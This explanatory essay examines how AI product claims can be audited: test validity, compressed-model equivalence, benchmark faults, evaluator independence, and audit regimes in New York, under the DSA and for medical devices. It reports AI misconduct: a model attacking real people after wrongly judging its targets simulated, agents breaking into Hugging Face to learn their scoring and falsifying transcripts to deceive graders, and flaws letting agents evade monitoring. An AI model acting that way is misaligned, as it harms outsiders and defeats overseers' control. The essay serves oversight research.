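Asking a model what it would do takes far fewer resources than watching it act, but the answers can be a poor guide to how it actually behaves. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a supposedly contained exercise, and the model took actions against real people unconnected to the test. This happened in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

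UK AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They observed what the model did and also asked it directly about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it answered that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

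A developer that tested such a model only with questions about right and wrong could report an excellent score, but the score would provide little evidence of what the model does when it has tools and a goal. In terms of the formal condition, a model that acts on its stated judgment and one that ignores it could give identical answers. Evidence for a claim about an agent's conduct therefore has to include its actions.

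Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in tests of a model's actions as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. The developer can argue that the model would behave better in real use, but the advice seems right because the model's reasons for believing in a simulation were often invalid and it could use the same reasons in real work.

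Still, the rate of 9 in 43 comes from runs in which UK AISI had deliberately turned internet access on and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. It therefore isn't an estimate for Anthropic's customers. An auditor could report from these runs that the underlying model sometimes exceeds its instructions under those conditions. To say how often the product does so, the auditor would have to rerun the test with the safeguards on.

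### Equal scores from different models

A published score may also come from a slightly different model than the one in use. Companies often make a model cheaper to run by storing its parameters with less precision, then describe the compressed version as practically equal to the original. If the chatbot company used a compressed model, it might rely on such a description to cite the original's test results.

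Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 17 of these statements from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. Of the 16 that met the audit's criteria, none had specified in advance how large a difference would still count as equal, and none came with the individual answers a reader would need to check it. Five reported too little to assess at all. Singh concludes that the published evidence doesn't establish the claims, but doesn't call any of them false. The proposed audit report would contain this kind of verdict.

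One of Singh's experiments shows that models with similar scores can behave differently. Two compressed versions of the same small model took a test of 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first scored 74.28% and the second 73.70%. But only the first version was right on 9.12% of the problems, and only the second on 8.54%. One version was therefore right and the other wrong on 17.66% of the problems, but these differences nearly cancelled out in the total scores.

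The number of problems needed to show that two versions are equal within a margin m depends on p, the share of problems on which only one of them is right:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / m²

The two constants allow a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the versions equal and give an 80% chance of confirming that they are equal when they are. With p = 0.1766 and a margin of two points (m = 0.02), n is about 2,730, so 1,000 problems were too few to show that the versions are equally accurate, though they may be. Halving the margin to one point would quadruple the requirement to about 10,900.

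Across 1,707 comparisons in public data, Singh found that the share of answers that changed was typically about five times the difference in scores. In 145 of the comparisons the scores were identical, yet in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Even if many answers change, a model can still be "as accurate as the original, within two points" as long as the changes balance, but it isn't "interchangeable with the original", because different patients would get the wrong answers. Stating a margin and publishing individual answers would also help outsiders check a "similarly safe or safer" comparison under the EU's Code of Practice.

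### Faults in the tests themselves

A score can be an inaccurate measure of performance even on the test itself. Singh also found a case in which changing the software used to extract a model's final answer moved its score on the same mathematics test from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the model's output was the same.

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, looked for faults in nine public benchmarks that test whether AI systems can apply written rules to individual cases. In one set of 96 tax questions, the scoring program deleted decimal points before reading the answer, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million when the reference answer was $259,487. Correcting the program raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

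Other faults made systems look better than they were. In a test for office agents, the agent has to tell each manager what some equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the right cost and the wrong verdict on the budget, and the scoring program gave those replies full marks. Another benchmark required a gap of at most one hour between appointments, but its program accepted gaps of up to 24 hours. These faults show that an auditor has to read some of the answers as well as recalculate the scores, because rerunning the same test would repeat both the overcounting and the undercounting. The researchers picked the benchmarks deliberately and examined some only in part, so their results don't show how common such faults are.

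Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that faults accumulate in tests of agents because these tests have several stages, and each can go wrong. Someone creates the tasks, a language model often plays the user, and a person or program judges the result. Caban cites a review of 10 agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Another study found that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. The simulated users also represented speakers of African American Vernacular English less accurately than speakers of Standard American English, so a chatbot that passed a test with simulated patients might serve some real patients worse.

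At the judging stage, agreement between graders can be misleading. Suppose two graders each approve 90% of a chatbot's answers. If both approved answers at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 85% of the time, they are only 3 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18, which is 0.17 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure that corrects for chance. For any score that decides whether a system goes into use, Caban suggests a minimum agreement of 0.80 on such a scale. A reviewer could adopt that threshold immediately, although nobody has shown that 0.80 is the right number.

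Caban's broader model multiplies the validity of the stages. If the stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of what a test should measure, the whole test keeps at most 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it should be treated only as one. It isn't clear what "70% valid" would mean for a set of tasks, and Caban couldn't calculate the third factor for any of the benchmark configurations in the paper. Even without the formula, a reviewer who checks only the graders can miss a fault in the tasks.

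### Which claims tests can support

Tests can support a narrow claim about something they measured directly, provided the claim names the version tested. The invented finding on the CV-screening tool met these conditions. For now, tests mostly can't support claims about what a model will do in untested situations, particularly when the model may recognise that it is being tested.

| Claim | Can tests support it? | What the evidence would have to include |
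|---|---|---|
| "This version recognises at least 98% of emergencies in messages from adults at these clinics" | Yes | A large random sample of the clinics' own messages, and graders who agree well beyond chance |
| "It answers consistently when patients reword a question" | Yes, for the kinds of question in the test | Repeated runs and variants |
| "The compressed version is as accurate as the original, within two points" | Yes, on the tasks in the test | The same questions for both, and enough of them for the margin |
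| "It passed a medical exam, so its advice to patients is good" | Not from the exam alone | A study of advice to real patients |
| "It stays within its instructions" | Only for tested conditions, and one bad run can refute it | Observed actions, with the product's own safeguards on |
| "It behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test" | Not yet | A reliable way to compare tested and untested behaviour |

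Opponents who expect honest auditors to return "undecided" almost every time are therefore right about only some claims. The first three claims in the table are usually hard to settle because nobody has run a suitable test or the vendor left out details a reader would need. An audit requirement could help with both problems. The last two claims would remain undecided even if the vendor cooperated fully.

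Test results can partly support claims about rare failures. If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 conversations, a vendor would need about 300,000 clean runs. Software can produce that many, but the calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which no number of runs can establish.

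The claims that people worry about most are among the hardest to support. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, AISI distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave, and describes the second kind as "still nascent". OpenAI's numerical thresholds for laboratory knowledge belong to the first kind. Examples of Astra troubleshooting virology experiments are enough to show that it can, but showing that it won't deceive its users requires covering situations that the testers never thought of. Caban also cites an analysis of almost 195,000 public benchmark questions, none of which tested abilities such as evading human oversight or self-replication. Developers and government institutes test some of these abilities privately, but customers can't inspect the results.

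Evidence from real use could fill part of the gap. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors need to sample a model's work when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt objected that sampling real interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Sampling also can't inform the first decision to release a model, because there is no ordinary use to sample yet. For the chatbot, the AI Act allows a pre-sale trial with real patients, which could supply some of that evidence.

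## Can auditors see enough and stay independent?

An auditor can judge only the evidence the company shows them. Since 2025, outsiders have examined an incident, monitoring systems and written risk arguments at OpenAI and Anthropic, and have usually published the terms they worked under. These reviews concern the safety of frontier models, not claims about products such as the CV tool, but they still give a good idea of what an outsider can learn in a few days or weeks and what a company can withhold.

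### Six days with the Hugging Face records

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. Two worked for the nonprofit METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how a program would score their work.

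OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for the three investigators to read, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

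The AI readers produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on that model. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. Their counts of agents are probably more reliable than their account of the agents' motives, which depends more on interpreting the transcripts.

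The original plan was for a two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them a broader set after they pointed out gaps. To check the broader set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The reviewer of the CV tool made a similar check against a list of applications from the retailer, not the vendor, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to deceive the scoring program.

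OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and both sides agreed on seven questions. These left out earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had proposed that a full investigation also trace the causes in training and assess the fixes, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also published its own report on the incident. The investigators did not see it beforehand, and their task did not include checking its claims, which is where an auditor of deployment claims would have started.

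METR took no payment apart from the credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state in the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

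METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that treating a company harshly might discourage others from inviting outsiders in. They admit in a footnote that this affected some judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. This is a good argument for a legal requirement, because auditors with a legal right of access wouldn't depend on companies to invite them. But if the company chooses its auditor, the auditor might still worry about getting the next contract.

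### Three weeks inside OpenAI's monitoring system

Another METR employee and another Redwood employee had more time and much deeper access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their visit, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. The visitors could read OpenAI's code, internal documents and the configuration of the system that monitors its agents for misbehaviour. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several previously unknown weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring.

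METR gave OpenAI's research and security staff a 61-page report and published a shorter account in October. OpenAI has since said that it fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). METR examined the system as it stood on 21 July and left out changes that OpenAI was already making. Its findings therefore can't support a claim that the monitoring works now, which would require another test.

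METR also lists a three-week exercise of the same kind at Anthropic, which found several new weaknesses there.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports assess the company's reasoning and come closer to the proposed audit report. METR published one review on sabotage in October 2025 and another in March 2026. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of models automating AI research.

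For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw evidence that the public couldn't see, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every place where this material had influenced its conclusions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information for their later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review.

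If a company can veto publication of a review, the review is less informative even if the company never uses the veto. If a company blocked every unfavourable review, all the published ones would be favourable, and readers couldn't tell this apart from a good safety record. An auditor could reduce the problem by announcing each review before starting it, since readers would then notice if one never appeared.

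The terms have varied even for the same auditor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR thanked all four for giving it more editorial independence than in earlier work. But METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

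### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more permanent arrangement on 12 September 2026. He wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and outside evaluators to work inside the companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings.

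There are good reasons to put evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and an outsider can't check those by questioning the model.

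Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that Amodei's view of what this would take was "extremely naive". He thinks an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with no documents, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily". He also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match each role in the development team. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports him. The investigators talked to nine OpenAI researchers and learned from them how the company had assembled its data. But they also learned a great deal from a very large number of documents, with help from unreliable AI readers.

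Chiodo also objects that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The objection is hard to reconcile with Chiodo's demand for access to people, since auditors who talk to staff every day are the most likely to befriend them. Short visits would limit the friendships, but auditors who leave after three weeks can't see whether the company fixes the problems they found. Replacing part of the team every few months might be a reasonable compromise.

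Amodei would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company reserving any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. A complete ban on redactions would be hard to defend, because some findings could help an attacker. But a company can describe almost any embarrassing detail as proprietary, so the auditor at least needs the right to tell readers when a redaction affected a conclusion.

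### What the companies have agreed to

Anthropic kept its commitment through hard bargaining. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays two people's account that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to ban evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, which would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

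On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

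OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The pilots OpenAI announced in November offer less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a few models and some of OpenAI's alignment tests. They can request more access, subject to OpenAI's approval. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

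Apollo Research's pilot looks most like an audit of claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will study "subversion", which means a model undermining the controls on itself or its successors. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes, lists four claims for Apollo to assess:

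- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it.

A published finding on each of these would be very close to the proposed audit report, though it would cover only safety. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches the team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

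Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

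On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI's limits on access could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models might act against users. If so, the right verdict would be "undecided", with an explanation of which access was missing. Apollo's terms allow it to publish that explanation.

### Who pays, who selects and who publishes

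| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the reviewer | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | No fee, but OpenAI gave free credits | OpenAI invited METR | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI approves each team member | Transluce, subject to redactions and the ban on internal-only models |
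| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic keeps a right to approve reports by evaluators new to it |
| Illinois audit from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer publishes a redacted copy |
| Notified body under the AI Act | The provider | Usually the provider, from bodies that authorities have designated | The body gives its reasons to the provider, and authorities can ask for them |

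In every row, the company under review pays the costs or chooses the reviewer, and usually does both. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

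Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can survive losing one client, but the people it assigns to Anthropic may feel less secure about giving bad news.

The rules for notified bodies are stricter. Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It also bars the body from work that could compromise its judgment, particularly consultancy. A notified body probably couldn't accept the role Goodfire will have at OpenAI. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers so that they can improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire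 for more than $5 billion.

Authorities also decide who is qualified to be a notified body, whereas OpenAI approves Transluce's staff. If a provider won't hand over test data, the notified body can refuse the certificate, while Transluce can only tell the public that OpenAI said no. But Transluce will publish a report, which a notified body doesn't have to do. Auditors writing the proposed report would need both a notified body's power to demand evidence and an embedded evaluator's right to publish.

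### Standards for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions under which third-party evaluators operate. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot, which should make it easier to compare one evaluator's independence and access with another's.

AEF-1 hasn't settled how embedded evaluation should work. In September, Anthropic wrote that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and in November OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations. But OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations recommends that a report specify which claim a test addresses, and auditors could do this without waiting for a formal standard.

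### Which claims each kind of access could support

| What the auditor can examine | Example | A claim it could support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's written argument | METR's review of Anthropic's August report | "The conclusion follows from the evidence in the report" | Whether that evidence is accurate and complete |
| A finished model | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | "This version can do this task" | What happened during training and internal use |
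| Records that the company provides | METR's Hugging Face investigation | "These agents did this between these dates" | Other incidents, and whether the fixes work |
| Code, internal documents and staff | METR and Redwood's three-week visit | "The monitoring system had these weaknesses in July" | Whether it has others, and whether it is secure now |
| Training, internal use and staff over several months | METR's team at Anthropic | "We found no sign that training rewarded subversion" | Anything the model hid successfully |

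An auditor of the CV tool would need only the tool, the vendor's test records and the retailer's list of applications, not access to the underlying model or the engineers who trained it. The auditor can also check the claim about how the chatbot handles emergencies without that access, by running the chatbot on the clinic's own messages with safeguards for patients' privacy. Limited access is mainly an obstacle to checking claims about what a model might conceal, especially when the model may behave differently because it recognises a test.

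Auditors of smaller products may find it harder to stay independent. METR and Transluce can decline fees from OpenAI because they have other funding and consider frontier models important enough to study anyway. A vendor of hiring software is unlikely to find a nonprofit willing to audit its tool for free, so it would probably choose and pay a commercial auditor. Lawmakers could instead have an authority assign auditors and pay them from a fund to which all vendors contribute. The vendor would still bear part of the cost, but it couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work.

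## Do required audit reports change decisions?

An auditor with full access and a secure income can still write a report that nobody acts on. Outsiders have published hundreds of evaluations of frontier AI since 2023, which provide some evidence of how developers react, although the law rarely required developers to take part or reply. Compulsory audits have a longer record under New York City's rules on hiring tools and the EU's rules on online platforms and medical devices.

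### How frontier developers respond to outside findings

The largest count of developers' reactions is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which four researchers published through the Harvard centre in November 2026. They collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, then narrowed the findings in stages:

- 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 contained 1,120 distinct findings.
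- 211 of these were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 of the 211 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had defined beforehand.

The researchers checked whether the company had publicly responded to each of the 179 findings in proportion to the risk. To count, the company had to have documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings (86.0%). Policymakers had visibly taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

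Suppose an institute reports that a certain kind of prompt gets a model to explain how to make a toxin. If the developer announces a new filter and credits the institute, the response counts. If the developer adds the same filter without telling anyone, the finding is still counted among the 154. The 86.0% can therefore include findings that companies acted on. Developers can have good reasons to fix a security flaw quietly.

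Public records can also make outside evaluation look more effective than it is. A developer may credit an outsider for a fix it had already planned, and an announced fix may not work.

The Belfer study also couldn't include findings that developers kept evaluators from publishing, under what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls "exit clauses". It didn't cover customers' decisions either, so a clinic that read an evaluation and decided against a chatbot wouldn't appear in its data.

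Even so, the study gives good reason to require developers to reply publicly to each significant finding, because outsiders could then tell whether a developer had fixed a problem without announcing it or had not fixed it at all. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up could make companies react more consistently.

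### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City already requires audits of products like the CV tool. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

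The auditor's main calculation is an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool recommends 30% of women and 50% of men for interview, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to stop using a tool with a low one, although discrimination law still applies. The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so an employer could comply without publishing anything about how the tool treats older applicants.

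For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found posted audit reports from only 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from only 13 (3.3%). According to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, the researchers concluded that the law had very limited value for job seekers.

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer that lets a CV tool's score overrule its recruiters needs an audit, but one that gives the same tool's score equal weight with an interview and a reference doesn't. Each employer makes this judgment itself and doesn't have to publish it. An outsider who finds no report on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt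 or is ignoring the law. The study calls this "null compliance".

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book about hiring algorithms, told SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless" and that the low numbers didn't surprise her, given employers' discretion. Employers may also have a reason to decide that their tools are exempt and publish nothing, because a published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected candidate bring a discrimination claim.

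New York's regulator, DCWP, could have challenged doubtful exemptions but rarely did. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called it "ineffective", partly because DCWP handled complaints badly and its own compliance checks were inaccurate. AI Audits USA, a commercial site, reports that DCWP found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group. This suggests that the city missed a lot, although fewer than 17 companies may have been at fault because one company can account for several instances.

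Complaints are also a poor way to enforce this law, because candidates learn about the tool from the notice and won't know to complain if the employer doesn't post one.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised improvements. DCI sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at DCWP under a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. If more employers start posting audits, that will be evidence that weak enforcement was a large part of the problem, but if they don't, the exemption is the more likely cause.

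### Online platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, leaves much less room for null compliance. The European Commission decides which platforms and search engines count as "very large", based on a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to hire an independent auditor at least once a year.

The auditor judges each obligation separately. Under the rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), auditors need reasonable assurance for their conclusions and can give three opinions:

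- **Positive:** the company has complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the company has complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks that the company supplied, or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion.
- **Negative:** the company has not complied.

If an opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend measures and a timeframe. The company then has a month to adopt a report on what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but it has to give reasons and describe any alternative measures. The audit report and the company's report both become public, with sensitive details removed.

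The first two rounds produced these results, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* and KPMG (2026):

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services due for audit | 19 | 23, of which two had not published in time |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 18 | 19 |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
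| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Almost every service fails overall because one failed obligation is enough. The results for single obligations are more informative, but KPMG, which calculated them, is itself one of the auditors. Four services were new in 2025, and one of the harshest auditors had lost a client. The three percentages add up to 100 in each year, so they apparently exclude obligations on which auditors gave no opinion. The fall in negative opinions therefore doesn't establish that companies improved between the rounds, though they may well have.

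Auditors declined to give opinions on many important provisions. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that, in Facebook's first audit, Ernst & Young gave no conclusion on 14 provisions that the Commission was investigating. The firm argued that the investigators might have contrary evidence it hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for these omissions, which affect the provisions where a second opinion would be most useful.

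Auditors also relied on the platforms' own definitions. The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook defined "frequently" as seven or more violations in a year. Holznagel found no instance of Ernst & Young challenging Facebook's interpretation of the law. An auditor who accepted an AI developer's thresholds without question would repeat this mistake. Some of the platforms' auditors also declined to give any opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed or worked.

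A company can reject an auditor's recommendations and then hire a different auditor, as the social network X did. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave conclusions even on obligations the Commission was investigating, and some were negative. For example, FTI found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendation system affected risks. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X refused to carry out the recommendations on these obligations, arguing that the Commission might reach a different view. X then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. Changing auditors is legal and can protect independence, but here it meant that the next report no longer included the critical opinion.

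Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor but again refused to introduce site-wide age verification in the third round, which was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. It argued that age verification would drive users to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

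The Commission penalises platforms on the basis of its own findings. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges. Its investigation of X's risk management, which FTI criticised most harshly, was still open at the time. It has since fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million. In November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act (European Commission, 2026). It isn't clear that audit reports contributed to any of these decisions.

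Official guidance seems to have had a more visible effect. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with them, which the companies hadn't done a year earlier. Snapchat, for instance, now lists the risk of children under 13 getting access to its platform. These changes in what companies write may not have made children any safer, but they suggest that auditors would have more influence if a public body set the criteria.

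### The PIP breast implants

The maker of a higher-risk medical device can't reject a negative finding, because it needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell the device. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had its certificate and still sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone that didn't meet quality standards, until the French authorities stopped it in 2010.

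The notified body, Germany's TÜV Rheinland, assessed PIP's quality-management system and the design described in its documents, which specified an approved gel. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants themselves inspected. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

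The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV could therefore have done what EU law ordinarily required without learning what was in the implants. Whether patients could claim damages depended on national law, and courts in Germany and France reached different results.

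The certificate failed even though TÜV could have blocked sales by refusing to issue it. Publishing TÜV's full report might have helped a little, because an expert reader could have noticed that nobody had tested an implant from the production line. But most patients wouldn't have known to look for that, and a short certificate wouldn't have included it.

In 2013, the European Commission responded by recommending that notified bodies make unannounced visits and by tightening supervision of those bodies. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 then made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years, with tests of samples. For the highest-risk devices, inspectors also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantity of material the maker bought matches the number of devices it made, which is aimed at PIP's kind of fraud. Makers of implants must also publish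 a summary of safety and clinical performance, which the notified body validates.

### Applying this to system cards and conformity files

| Regime | Who decides that the duty applies | What follows a bad finding | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer, in practice | Nothing under that law | A summary, if the employer posts one |
| Digital Services Act | The Commission | A public reply, which may reject the advice | The audit and the reply, with redactions |
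| Medical devices when PIP was on sale | The law, by type of device | No certificate and no sale | Mainly the CE mark |
| Medical devices under the 2017 regulation | The law, by type of device | No certificate and no sale | Also a validated summary for implants and other highest-risk devices |

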